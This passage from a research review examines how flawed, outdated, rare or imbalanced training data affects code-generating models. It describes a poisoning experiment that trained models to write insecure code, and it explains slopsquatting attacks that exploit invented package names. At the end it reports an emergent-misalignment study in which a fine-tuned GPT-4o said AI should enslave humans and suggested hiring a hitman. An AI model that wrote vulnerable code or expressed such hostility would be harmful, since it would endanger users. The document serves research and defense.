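|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7 billion parameters | 152 | 159 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, 16 billion | 137 | 167 | 34 |
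| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 126 | 154 | 26 |

Training on the rewritten data reduced smells by 61% to 83% compared with training on the original data. Most of the smells were badly formed names, which are easy to correct and rarely do much harm. Excluding those names, the reductions were still 58% to 80%. The models also got better at filling in a missing line so that a program passed its tests. Qwen2.5-Coder, for example, succeeded 88.3% of the time after training on the rewritten data, compared with 78.7% after training on the original.

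This agrees with Improta and colleagues' result for maintainability and extends it to larger models. It has the same weakness, because the study used SonarQube both to select code for rewriting and to evaluate the output. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 also wrote part of the new training data, so the models may have learned its general coding style as well as the specific corrections. A fairer comparison would include functions that the same model had rewritten without removing their smells. In 50 projects that had tests, 8.7% of the changes altered what the code did.

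### Cleaning the data for pre-training

These experiments all cleaned data for fine-tuning, after the model had already learned from much uncleaned code. In *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) worked at a stage closer to initial pre-training. They continued pre-training Llama 3.1, a general model with 8 billion parameters, on 50 billion more tokens, 16% of which were Python code from The Stack v2.

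One of their filters removed every file that Python 3.10 could not compile, which reduced the collection from about 41 million files to 37 million. It would have removed many programs written for Python 2 as well as broken ones. The amount of training stayed the same because no model used up its whole collection of code. Training on the filtered collection used other files in place of the deleted ones, so this experiment doesn't have the size problem in Improta and colleagues' design.

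| Python files used | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| All files | 36.9% | 31.4% |
| Files that compile | 37.9% | 31.1% |
| Files that compile and pass a style check | 39.5% | 33.2% |
| The same files, rewritten for style | 48.6% | 41.1% |

He and colleagues cite the compilation filter as evidence that removing broken code makes generated code more correct. But the gain on HumanEval was only one percentage point, and there was a slight loss on HumanEval+, which uses the same problems but tests each answer more thoroughly. Earlier in training, after 30 billion tokens, the model trained on files that compile was ahead by 3.0 points on HumanEval and 1.7 on HumanEval+. The filter may help a model learn faster without making it much better by the end of training.

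Fujii and colleagues measured how often the model's programs worked, but did not count syntax errors or security flaws in them. Their results therefore can't show whether the model wrote fewer broken programs because it had seen fewer in training.

Rewriting the code helped much more than filtering it. Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters, first rewrote the files to follow a style guide, which added about nine points on HumanEval. A second rewrite made the programs more efficient and less dependent on outside code, and added another five or six points. As in Xue and colleagues' experiment, some of the gain may come from learning the habits of the stronger model that rewrote the code.

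One side effect of the rewriting is good evidence for the distribution pathway. The style guide calls for lower-case function names, such as `is_power_of_two`. After training on the rewritten files, the model scored about ten points lower on MBPP, another set of short Python problems. Fujii and colleagues found that it was renaming functions in the new style, so tests that called them by names such as `is_Power_Of_Two` failed. The model had learned a naming habit from millions of different files and applied it in new programs, a result that copying any particular file would not produce.

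Other attempts to improve training data have had mixed results. He et al. describe DataRecipe, a method that helped every model tested when researchers applied all its changes together. Two of its corrections, tried separately, made no significant difference overall. Removing long files helped models solve short problems when training was brief, but the benefit disappeared with more training. Kadam reports that when the developers of OpenCoder, an open code model, selected projects by their number of GitHub stars (users' bookmarks), the data became less varied and the model got worse. Filtering out flawed code may also remove something the model needs.

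### Adding flaws in measured amounts

Researchers can also run the experiment in reverse by adding flawed examples to the training data and measuring how the output changes. If flawed examples cause flawed output, adding more of them should make the output worse. Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2023) did this in *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators* to study how an attacker might corrupt a model.

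The researchers built a small dataset of Python snippets with English descriptions, 255 of which had both a secure and an insecure snippet. They divided these pairs into three groups by type of weakness: unsafe handling of outside input, insecure settings, and poor protection of data. They then trained models after replacing 5 to 40 secure snippets with insecure ones from a single group, keeping the descriptions and the size of the dataset the same. People inspected the generated code, so no single tool both prepared the data and judged the result.

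Without insecure examples, none of the models wrote a vulnerable snippet for any of the 100 test descriptions. (A true rate of up to about 3% could still produce no cases in 100.) With 20 insecure examples, or 2.9% of the training data, the results were:

| Model | Unsafe input | Insecure settings | Poor data protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 41% | 36% | 33% |
| CodeBERT | 12% | 27% | 33% |
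| Seq2Seq | 9% | 9% | 6% |

CodeT5+ and CodeBERT had already been pre-trained, while Seq2Seq had not. For the two pre-trained models, every five additional insecure examples raised the rate of vulnerable output by about 5.3 percentage points on average. With 40 examples, the rate was as high as 81%.

Cotroneo and colleagues point out that 81% is more than thirteen times the share of insecure examples in the training data, which was then about 6%. This comparison overstates how sensitive the models are to a few bad examples, because the other 94% of the data mostly concerned other tasks. Two of the groups had 73 insecure snippets each, and the test set used 33 descriptions from each group. That left 40 in each for training, so at the largest dose, every remaining example in those groups seems to have been insecure.

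By the same arithmetic, 20 insecure examples made up half of the training examples in those two groups. The pre-trained models wrote vulnerable code only 27% to 36% of the time, so they were not amplifying the flaw. The comparison is rough, because the models may have learned related habits from other snippets in the dataset, and they generated code by searching for likely outputs, which tends to suppress less common choices.

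These results are good evidence that insecure examples can cause insecure output in new tasks. They don't show how large the effect is in ordinary training, where nobody arranges for most examples of a task to share the same weakness and a model learns from far more than a few hundred examples. The snippets were also very short (the insecure ones averaged about 24 tokens), so a model could have memorised one and reused it for a similar description.

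### Why cleaning can't separate the two pathways

Deleting a flawed function removes a specific text that the model might have memorised and makes that kind of flaw less common in the data. The output should therefore improve whether its flaws come from memorisation or from the learned distribution. Improta and colleagues deleted every function that Semgrep had flagged, which left no examples of the flaw patterns it detects.

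Testing the models on new descriptions doesn't fully rule out memorisation. After fine-tuning, 11% of the model's functions were identical to the ones programmers had written for the test descriptions, compared with 3% before. Many of these functions may be short and predictable, and others may have had copies in the training data. The researchers did not work out how many of the flawed outputs matched a training function, so the experiment can't show how much of the 63% improvement came from each pathway.

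To separate the pathways, an experiment has to change one thing and keep the other fixed. Take again the corpus with 800 wrong age checks out of 10,000, plus 200 copies of a file with the same mistake, which bring the share of wrong checks to 9.8%. Researchers could train models on four versions of this corpus:

| Version of the corpus | Wrong checks | Does the model reproduce the copied file? | Predicted error rate in new programs |
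|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.8% | Yes | 9.8% |
| Replace the 200 copies with 200 different programs that make the same mistake | 9.8% | No | 9.8% |
| Keep the 200 copies and correct the other 800 checks | 2.0% | Yes | 2.0% |
| Correct all 1,000 wrong checks and replace the copied file with different programs | 0% | No | 0% |

As before, the predictions assume a model that matches the frequencies exactly and is sampled at temperature 1. They also assume that errors in new programs come from the distribution pathway. If those errors came mainly from the memorised file, the second and third versions would give the opposite result. Replacing the copies would make the errors much rarer in new programs, while correcting the other 800 checks would make little difference.

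The researchers would need to prompt each model both with the opening of the copied file and with requests for new programs that include an age check. They should also train several models on each version to measure how much the results vary by chance, and test the generated code by running it instead of relying on a static analyser.

Creating the second version is the hardest part. The 200 replacement programs must share the mistake without being near-copies, or the model might memorise their common text. One way would be to take 200 unrelated programs with a correct age check and change only the operator. Their logic should differ too, since Meeus and colleagues found that models can reproduce the logic of a function in different words.

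Such an experiment is feasible with a small model. Improta and colleagues took roughly 48 hours to fine-tune DeepSeek-Coder on about four million functions, using three consumer graphics cards. Training three models on each of the four versions would take twelve runs, or about 24 days on the same machine. This would test what a model learns in fine-tuning. Each run in Fujii and colleagues' larger experiment took about 1,580 hours of processor time on high-end H100 chips, so twelve runs at that scale would need nearly 19,000 hours.

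## How can a corpus of sound code still produce flawed output?

The cleaning experiments looked for faults inside individual files. Even when each file is sound, a model can write broken code because the examples in the corpus are out of date, too few, too repetitive or in the wrong proportions.

### Code that was correct when its author wrote it

A deprecated function keeps working until a later release removes it, but programmers are told to replace it. In August 2019 PyTorch's developers deprecated `torch.gels`, a function in their machine-learning library, in favour of `torch.lstsq`. In June 2021 they deprecated `torch.lstsq` in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq`.

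A model might write the old call because the corpus has many examples of it, or because it has few of the new one. Suppose the corpus has 900 old calls and 100 new ones in similar contexts. A model that matches those frequencies writes the new call 10% of the time. Either deleting 800 old calls or adding 800 new ones would raise this to 50%, so you can't tell from the output alone which was the problem.

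In *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected 145 pairs of old and replacement functions from eight Python libraries. They then found 9,022 places in public code that used an old function and 19,103 that used a replacement. They gave seven models, including GPT-3.5, the code before each of these calls and had them generate the next line with greedy decoding.

The models wrote either the old function or the new one in only 9% to 23% of cases. When they did, they chose the old one 70% to 90% of the time in outdated code and 9% to 18% of the time in up-to-date code. The old calls in up-to-date code are the clearer sign of a flaw, because an old call in an outdated program may be right for the library version the program uses.

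Wang and colleagues treat the public code they searched as a rough guide to the models' training data. New calls outnumbered old ones two to one in that code, so an overall shortage of new calls can't explain why the models so often chose the old call in outdated code. A better explanation is that old calls tend to appear next to other old code, and the models learned that association. The six open models gave the old call a higher probability than the new one in outdated code, and the reverse in up-to-date code.

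Context helps less when a library changes a function's name and little else. PyTorch moved many functions without changing how they work, and the models generated the old version 50% to 70% of the time, compared with under 20% for scikit-learn. Old calls made up similar shares of the public code for both libraries (42% and 45%), so their frequency alone does not explain the difference.

The models may also have trained on some of the files used in the test and memorised the line. That probably explains only a small part of the result, since models that had memorised these files should have written one of the two functions in far more than 23% of cases.

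### Changes that a model has hardly seen

Rust, a programming language with a new release about every six weeks, allows a test of what happens when examples of a change are missing. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RustEvo^2*, turned 588 changes to Rust and its libraries into programming tasks. For five models, they compared 204 tasks based on releases from July to October 2023 with 220 based on releases from September 2024 to January 2025, after all the models' training data ended. The figures are the average shares of tasks solved on the first attempt:

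| | Changes before the training data ended | Changes after it ended | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the function | 56.1% | 32.5% | 23.6 |
| Information about the function supplied | 70.9% | 41.4% | 29.5 |

The first row seems to show the effect of missing examples, but missing knowledge is unlikely to be the whole problem, because supplying the information widened the gap instead of narrowing it. Liang and colleagues suggest that models use such information better when they already know the function. The later tasks may also have been harder. Models solved 65.8% of tasks that involved newly approved functions but 38.0% of those where a function's behaviour had changed, so a different mix of changes could produce part of the gap. Giving the same tasks to models trained before and after a change would be a fairer test.

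*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on about 125,000 questions about PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. The models had to fill in a missing call in a real program, or give a function's name or its list of inputs. GPT-5.5 scored 92.3% on functions that had stayed the same in every release tested and 86.1% on those that a release had added, removed or altered. Across the models, the gap was widest for the newest releases. Stating the library version in the prompt did not help, but describing the function raised scores by 10 to 20 percentage points.

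When GPT-5.5 had to name a changed function, about 1% or less of its answers were functions from the wrong release. Most of its wrong answers were other real functions or names that had never existed. Cipollone and colleagues explain that models fall back on common functions that work in most releases. Outdated inputs were more frequent, making up 4% to 6% of the inputs GPT-5.5 listed for functions whose inputs had changed.

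These results fit a shortage of new examples better than a surplus of old ones. The researchers also found that many public projects use library releases well behind the latest, so a new function may stay rare in public code for years. That could explain why the decline did not depend on how close a release was to a model's training cutoff. New functions may also be more specialised and so harder to identify.

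The data support both causes, in different situations. Old examples seem to matter most when the surrounding code is outdated, while a lack of new examples probably matters more for recent changes. None of these studies changed a model's training data, so the evidence for both is correlational. Deleting old code from the training data could also do harm, because a project that still runs PyTorch 1.8 needs `torch.lstsq`.

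### Functions and packages that do not exist

When a corpus has few examples of what a user needs, a model relies on examples of similar things. Many add-ons for Flask, a Python web framework, have names that combine "Flask" with a feature, such as Flask-Login and Flask-Mail. A model writing code for an unusual feature can follow the same pattern and produce an add-on name that nobody has registered, even if every example it learned from was correct.

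Cipollone and colleagues measured how often models invent functions. In one test, they gave each model a function's location in the library and a description that omitted its name, then asked for the name. For PyTorch functions that had changed between releases, GPT-5.1 gave a name that had never existed 34.2% of the time, compared with 5.0% for GPT-5.4 and 52.9% for the smallest Qwen3.5 model. Newer models can do much better. The researchers did not count how many examples of each function the models had trained on, so they did not measure the effect of rarity directly.

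Invented package names are a security risk because anyone can register a new name on PyPI or npm, the public registries for Python and JavaScript packages. An attacker can find a name that models often invent, publish malicious code under it, and wait for someone to install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, measured the problem by repeating an experiment that Spracklen and colleagues had run on 16 earlier models. Five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 each answered about 40,000 programming questions. In November 2026 Churilov checked the names they had suggested against both registries:

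| Models | Invented names as a share of package mentions |
|---|---|
| Earlier commercial models, average | 5.2% |
| Earlier open models, average | 21.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% |

The commercial models may not have improved. Churilov's earlier method, which was closer to Spracklen and colleagues' method, gave 4.61% to 6.08% for the same answers. Among other corrections, the new method no longer counts correct import statements as errors when the module name differs from the package name. DeepSeek V3.2's rate is far below the earlier average for open models, but it is the only open model in the new test, and smaller ones may still invent many names.

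According to He and colleagues, the earlier experiment found that models invented package names about 10% more often for recent topics. This fits the rarity explanation, since recent topics have had less time to accumulate examples. Rarity explains the difference between languages less well. All five newer models invented names more often in Python than in JavaScript, by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points, although Python is among the most common languages in public training data. Churilov suggests that Python's naming conventions are less consistent. Another possible reason is that npm has about 4.2 million registered names and PyPI has 857,000, so a made-up JavaScript name is more likely to match a real package by chance.

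All five models invented the same 104 package names, which would be very unlikely if their errors were independent. Churilov suggests that the models may have extended the same naming convention, as in the Flask example, or learned from tutorials that refer to a package by the wrong name. If the tutorials are responsible, the cause is defective text, and collecting more examples of rare packages would dilute that text but not remove it.

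Of the 2,282 package names that at least one model invented, people registered 25 within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

The best evidence that adding examples helps comes from HarmonyOS, Huawei's operating system, which has little public code. For *Knowledge-Graph-Driven Data Synthesis for Low-Resource Software Development* (2025), researchers had DeepSeek-V3 write 8,000 examples that use HarmonyOS functions. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on these raised the share of HarmonyOS tasks it solved from 8.3% to 25.0%. On one problem, the original model called methods that do not exist, while the fine-tuned model solved it.

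Another set of 8,000 examples, built from HarmonyOS documentation by a different method, raised the score only to 10.2%. The researchers attribute the difference to the first set's better coverage of how HarmonyOS functions work. The scores count every kind of failure, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from fewer invented functions.

### Output that repeats or never finishes

A model sometimes repeats nearly the same lines until it reaches its output limit, which cuts the program off. Earlier experiments showed that exact copies in a corpus encourage memorisation, but near-duplicate code might also teach a model that one block usually leads to a similar one. The first version of the review by He and colleagues called this narrowing of the model's choices "entropy collapse".

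*Code Copycat Conundrum* (2025) measured how common repetition was in the output of open code models with up to 34 billion parameters on standard coding tests. The researchers then read the outputs to identify recurring patterns. In their later version, He and colleagues link repetitive and cut-off responses to cloned code and similar tests in a corpus. This is a correlation, and repetition can also arise during generation.

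*Rethinking Repetition Problems of LLMs in Code Generation* (2025) describes a case in which CodeLlama, at temperature 0, wrote one Python `elif` ("otherwise, if") branch after another, each testing a different condition. The paper argues that each `elif` makes another more likely because the model predicts from the text it has already written, so the pattern becomes harder to break as it continues.

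Greedy decoding can cause an endless loop even without this reinforcement. Suppose chains of `elif` branches in the corpus average ten branches, and the chance of another branch is always 90%. A model that has learned this distribution perfectly writes chains that average ten branches at temperature 1. Under greedy decoding it never stops, because another branch is always the most likely choice. The training data in this example has no endless chains and need not have any near-duplicates.

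One way to test the effect of repetition would be to train one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without near-duplicates, keep the amount of training and the temperature the same, and count the loops in each model's output. In the closest result that He and colleagues describe, a model trained on a selected 30% to 40% of its instruction data did slightly better than one trained on all of it. The selection removed other poor examples as well as repetitive ones, so the result doesn't show the effect of removing repetition alone. Only three of the 101 links in their review concern redundancy.

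### The proportions of the mixture

Even when a corpus has enough examples of everything, their proportions affect what a model learns best. If category *k* makes up a share *w<sub>k</sub>* of the training tokens and has an average loss *L<sub>k</sub>*, training minimises

$$L=\sum_k w_k L_k$$

Suppose Python makes up 60% of the tokens and Go makes up 1%. Reducing the loss on Python by 0.01 lowers the total loss by 0.006, while reducing the loss on Go by 0.5 lowers it by only 0.005. If improving one language worsens the other, training favours a tiny improvement in Python over a large one in Go.

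The HarmonyOS researchers directly tested how the proportions of different training examples affect a model's scores. Simple examples used a single HarmonyOS function, and combined examples used several. The researchers fine-tuned three models on nine mixtures, with ratios of simple to combined examples ranging from 1:9 to 9:1. Scores rose as the share of simple examples increased, peaked at 8:2 and fell at 9:1. For Mistral-7B, 7:3 did as well as 8:2.

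However, the researchers kept the number of combined examples fixed and added simple ones, so the total amount of data changed too. The 8:2 mixture has 1,600 combined examples, which makes it possible to estimate the size of the others. In a separate test, the researchers varied the total while keeping the ratio at 8:2, which allows a fairer comparison for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B:

| Ratio of simple to combined examples | Estimated total | Tasks solved | Tasks solved with an 8:2 mixture of the same size |
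|---|---|---|---|
| 2:8 | 2,000 | 13.0% | 9.3% |
| 6:4 | 4,000 | 22.2% | 16.7% |
| 8:2 | 8,000 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 9:1 | 16,000 | 20.4% | Not tested |

At 4,000 examples, 6:4 scores higher than 8:2 for all three models. The 8:2 ratio may therefore have scored best in the reported results because it came with more data than the ratios below it. The lower score at 9:1 still suggests that too many simple examples can hurt performance.

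Another comparison gives better evidence that the mixture matters. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 10.2% of the tasks when trained only on the 6,400 simple examples, and 20.4% when trained on 6,000 examples at 8:2. The totals are similar, so the presence of combined examples probably accounts for most of the difference. Small differences are much weaker evidence, because the percentages imply a test of only 108 tasks. For example, this model solved 25 tasks at 7:3 and 27 at 8:2.

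No single mixture is likely to be best for all purposes. He et al. report that changing the mixture for Phi-4, a Microsoft model, affected scores on HumanEval and MBPP differently. They also describe experiments that varied how detailed the instructions were in MG-Verilog, a dataset for a chip-design language. A balanced mixture was consistently near the top, but the best one changed from test to test.

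### Does imbalance matter more than flawed code?

In the first version of their review, He and colleagues argued that severe imbalance in the training data "can be an even more profound driver" of bad output than explicitly flawed code. They cited, among other evidence, scores up to 40% higher in Python than in Go or C#. But the languages differ in more than their share of the training data, and the researchers did not compare the size of this effect with that of flawed code. They dropped the claim from the later version.

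Such a comparison needs experiments that change the training data. The mixture results come from experiments like this, as does some of the evidence on rarity, since the HarmonyOS researchers added examples of scarce functions. The evidence on age, repetition and invented package names is correlational, but several of the cleaning experiments on flawed code changed the data directly.

Even the controlled results are hard to compare. Improta and colleagues counted flaws that Semgrep recognises, while the HarmonyOS researchers counted programs that pass tests, so the results don't show which change would help more.

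The claim is plausible for some kinds of code, but the general ranking lacks support. A model trained on almost no HarmonyOS programs needs more examples, and deleting flawed ones would help it little. For database queries in Python, which have plenty of both safe and unsafe examples, correcting the unsafe ones is likely to help more than changing the balance between languages.

A fair test would make two versions of one corpus, correcting a given number of flawed files in one and replacing the same number of files in the other to improve its balance. Researchers would train several models on each version and run the same functional and security tests on their output. The result would still depend on how flawed and unbalanced the original corpus was, so they would need to repeat the test on several corpora.

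## Do models learn flawed code as a tendency that context or fine-tuning can bring out?

Flaws in code tend to cluster. A file with one careless mistake is more likely than most to have another, and code written for an old version of a library is usually outdated throughout. A model that learns these associations may write good code in one setting and bad code in another. For example, Wang and colleagues found that models chose deprecated functions far more often when the surrounding code was outdated.

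Models may also learn bugs and security holes as a tendency that context or further training can bring out. If so, the code in a prompt would make a model more likely to write code of the quality that usually accompanies it, even if the model doesn't recall any particular text. Further training could also change the quality of the model's code, even if the new training data contained no flawed code. This is a form of the distribution pathway in which the rate of a flaw depends on the prompt and any further training, as well as on how common the flaw was in the corpus.

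### How one bug can make another more likely

Suppose the corpus has several kinds of file, such as careful and careless ones. If *c* is the code so far and *k* is the kind of file, the probability of the next token *x* is

$$p(x\mid c)=\sum_k p(k\mid c)\,p(x\mid k,c)$$

The first factor is the chance that code like *c* comes from a file of kind *k*, and the second is how often *x* comes next in such files. The files don't need labels, because training reinforces any internal signal that improves the prediction, and the quality of the code so far is a useful one.

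Take the 10,000 age checks again, 800 of them wrong. Say that 1,000 of the checks are in careless files, which get half of them wrong, and the other 9,000 are in careful files, which get 300 wrong. Say also that 40% of the careless files and 2% of the careful ones have a loop error somewhere above the age check. A model that has learned these frequencies gives the following probabilities:

| Code above the age check | Chance that the file is careless | Chance of a wrong age check |
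|---|---|---|
| Nothing that reveals its quality | 10% | 8% |
| A loop with an error | 69% | 36% |
| A loop without an error | 6% | 6% |

The loop error has nothing to do with ages, yet it makes the wrong operator more than four times as likely.

### Codex after buggy prompts

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced Codex, Chen and colleagues (2021) predicted that the model would continue confused or insecure code with more of the same, even when it could write better code. To test this, they put example code with subtle bugs in its prompts. The bugs were off-by-one errors and single-character typos that let a program run but make its answer wrong.

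Codex wrote worse code when its prompt contained flawed examples than when it contained correct ones. Telling it to write correct code helped only a little. It also did worse with no examples than with correct ones, so context seems able to bring out better code as well as worse.

The gap in correctness between code written after clean prompts and code written after buggy ones grew with model size. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) notes that larger models still wrote more correct code overall, even after buggy prompts. Its explanation is that buggy code in the corpus is usually followed by more buggy code, so a model that imitates the corpus better will continue a bug with another bug.

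Chen and colleagues thought confusion from unusual input was unlikely to matter much, because they had chosen bugs that are common on GitHub. The effect also grew with model size, which counts against this explanation because larger models usually cope better with unusual input.

A later result looks much more dramatic but is weaker evidence for the hypothesis. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested four models on half-finished programs. They solved 41.1% to 54.9% of the tasks when the existing code was sound, and 0.5% to 3.1% when it had a potential bug. To see what the models had to do, consider this invented example:

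```python
def is_adult(age):
    if age < 18:
```

Most functions like this have `>=` in the second line and `return True` in the third. Here the third line has to be `return False`, and a model that writes the usual line fails because it has ignored the change, not because it has inferred that it is working on bad code. The paper reports that the most common completions often stayed the same after the change, which fits this account. In other cases the output changed a lot but was still wrong, perhaps because good code rarely shows how to work around a bug.

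### Do newer models still do this?

In *SoK*, a review that includes new experiments, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a related test on six newer models, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They took 200 C and C++ functions with known vulnerabilities. They gave each model either the vulnerable or the patched version of a function and asked it to write a new function in the same style for a different purpose. They then used a language model to judge whether the new function had the same type of weakness.

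On average, it found the weakness in 48.7% of the functions that followed vulnerable code and 45.4% of those that followed patched code. The increase ranged from 1.0 to 5.5 percentage points and was not statistically significant for any model. Three other prompts gave similar results, including one that told the model to copy the example's approach to error handling, "or lack thereof". Wu and colleagues conclude that modern models do not pick up vulnerabilities from a single example.

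That conclusion is a bit too strong. With 200 functions in each group, a test would usually miss a real increase of five points, and the rate rose in all six models. Across all the models, 584 of 1,200 functions were weak, against 545, a difference that could still be due to chance. The judging may also have been unreliable. In the paper's test of the six models as vulnerability detectors, their F1 scores (which combine missed flaws and false alarms, with 1 being perfect) were only 0.61 to 0.66. Errors by the judge would tend to hide a real difference.

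The cue was also weak, because a vulnerable function and its patched version may differ by a single line. The result suggests that one flawed example has at most a small effect on models from 2025, but we can't infer from it what happens in a project that is careless throughout. Newer models may well be less sensitive to such cues than Codex, because their later training rewards helping the user more than continuing the text.

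Explicit context still strongly affects current models. Wu, Ge and colleagues added one sentence asking for security and nearly doubled the rate at which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that both worked and was secure. The model could therefore write secure code much more often than it did without that sentence, as Chen and colleagues predicted. They also predicted that flawed surrounding code would make a model write worse code, but testing this on current models requires repeating the Codex experiment.

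### Settings in which people made mistakes

In *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (2022), Asare, Nagappan and Asokan tested Copilot with context from real C and C++ projects. For each of 153 vulnerabilities, they deleted the vulnerable lines and everything after them, then had Copilot continue from there. They prepared the files in a separate editor so that Copilot could not pick up the answer from an open file.

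| | Vulnerable version | Fixed version | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matches | 35 | 31 | 87 |
| After three programmers reviewed the rest | 51 (33.3%) | 39 (25.5%) | 63 (41.2%) |

Asare and colleagues conclude that Copilot is not as bad as human developers, because people had written the vulnerability in all 153 cases. But they chose only cases where people had written a vulnerability, as in the bug-fix datasets. They also did not check Copilot's output for other vulnerabilities, so the 63 suggestions in the last column may still be unsafe.

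The experiment shows that a model given the code leading up to a person's mistake often makes the same mistake, but it doesn't show why. The earlier code may have signalled carelessness, or it may just have made the flawed line the obvious next step. In one case, the programmer had left out a check on the input, and Copilot left it out too. Separating these explanations would have required a second version of each prompt, with the same task but better code around it.

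Copilot may also have memorised the code, because the projects were public and 43% of its suggestions exactly matched either the vulnerable or the fixed version. But if it had memorised the fixes, we would expect it to do better on the older ones, which had had longer to spread. Instead, it wrote the fix for 15.7% of the vulnerabilities published in 2017 (8 of 51) and 40.6% of those from 2019 (13 of 32), while its rate of vulnerable code stayed between 31% and 34%. These numbers are small, though.

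### Labelling good and bad code during training

If a model can learn which contexts go with bad code, developers could supply the context themselves. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tried this with style violations in Python. Their method, conditional training, works as follows:

1. A checking program scores every line of the training files for violations of PEP 8, Python's official style guide.
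2. The researchers insert a marker before each line, one for "good" and another for "bad", depending on the score.
3. The model trains on the marked files in the usual way.
4. When someone uses the model, the software puts the "good" marker at the start of the prompt.

The flawed lines stay in the corpus, so the model can still learn useful things from them, such as the names of library functions. But the model learns a separate distribution for each of the two markers, and the software prompts it with the marker for the better one.

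In the age-check example, a perfect checker would mark the 800 wrong lines "bad" and the other 9,200 "good". After the "good" marker, the model would never write the wrong operator, even though it had trained on all 800 mistakes. If the checker missed 200 of them, the error rate after the "good" marker would be 200 in 9,400, or 2.1%. A style checker would miss all 800, because `age > 18` is good style, and the rate would stay at 8%. Like the data cleaning described earlier, the method is limited by how well the checker detects mistakes.

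Korbak and colleagues trained small, 124-million-parameter models on 1.5 million Python files. Training with the labels led to fewer style violations than ordinary training. Filtering, which dropped the worst files and trained on the rest more than once, reduced violations further.

Whether filtering or labelling reduced the model's ability more depends on the measure. Filtering did more damage when the researchers compared each model's output with that of a much larger Codex model. On HumanEval, however, the labelled model fell behind the ordinary one, and only the filtered model caught up, when each model had 100 attempts per problem. The results support the idea that a model can learn from flawed code without writing it by default, but they don't show that labelling is better than filtering for code.

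Korbak and colleagues also tried adding the labels only after ordinary training on half or 90% of the data. On all three of their tasks (the other two concerned offensive text and personal information), these models generated more unwanted material than models trained with labels from the start. Unwanted behaviour may be hard to remove once a model has learned it. But the models given labels late were also trained on fewer labelled examples, which could explain the difference by itself.

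### Fine-tuning on text with no code in it

In another experiment, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 2,000 online comments, either toxic or benign, and then had them solve the HumanEval problems. The comments were not code, so the models had no new defects to memorise.

The researchers ran two static analysers on the output: the security tool Bandit, and Pylint, which looks for programming errors and bad practice in general. Their "vulnerability rate" is the sum of the two tools' rates:

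| Model and fine-tuning | Before fine-tuning | After benign comments | After toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 1 pass | 14.4% | 14.9% | 18.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 8 passes, larger updates | 14.4% | 15.5% | 20.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, 1 pass | 10.0% | 11.2% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, 1 pass, larger updates | 10.0% | 17.8% | 19.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, 2 passes | 10.0% | 11.8% | 13.4% |
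| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, 8 passes | 10.0% | 10.0% | 12.4% |

The paper's average increases of 27.3% for Llama and 9.5% for Qwen match the averages for toxic comments compared with benign ones, over the two Llama rows and the first two Qwen rows. They are not the effect of fine-tuning on non-code text in general. Compared with the original model, benign comments raised Llama's rate by only 3% to 8%, and toxic comments raised it by 28% to 41%.

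Almost all of the difference between Llama's code after toxic comments and after benign ones came from Pylint warnings, so it is doubtful that the toxic comments made the code less secure. Bandit's rate was 0.95% after one pass over the toxic comments and 1.20% after one pass over the benign ones. After eight passes the rates were 2.74% and 2.68%, both more than double the original model's 1.19%. Longer fine-tuning may therefore have made the code less secure whatever the comments contained, although a Llama model that went through the toxic comments 16 times had a rate of only 1.40%. HumanEval also consists of short puzzles that give a program few chances to be insecure, so the result is better described as an increase in warnings than as an increase in vulnerabilities.

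The comparison also has weaknesses. The significance tests seem to compare five evaluations of one fine-tuned model with five of another, so they don't account for variation between training runs. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen solved only 16% of the problems on the first attempt, while the much smaller Llama solved 49%. Such a low score for a large coding model suggests a fault in how the evaluation extracted or ran the model's programs.

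If the rise in warnings is real, the models must have learned the flawed patterns before fine-tuning. The patterns could be passages memorised in pre-training, but Salerno and colleagues found that fine-tuning makes such passages harder to extract, so a shift in the learned distribution is more likely. Fine-tuning on anything other than code might cause this shift by weakening the models' tendency to write good code. Both sets of comments were about the same length, so this effect should have been equal in both models, unless toxic comments are further from what the models normally write and so change them more. Alternatively, the models may associate hostile writing with careless code.

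Fine-tuning can also reduce weaknesses. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues fine-tuned five models, including GPT-5, on secure code, which removed more weaknesses than any of three prompting methods. All the methods, however, eliminated SQL injection in their tests. The prompting methods added no training, so the models must already have been able to write those queries safely. Missing input checks were harder to fix, and attempts to add them sometimes introduced new weaknesses.

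### Fine-tuning on insecure code

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment, first reported in February 2025, that bears on whether training on bad code changes anything besides code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer had a security hole. The requests didn't mention security, and the answers were only code, with no comment or explanation.

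The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give hostile or harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested that someone who was tired of their husband hire a hitman. On eight selected questions, it gave such answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 after the same fine-tuning. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

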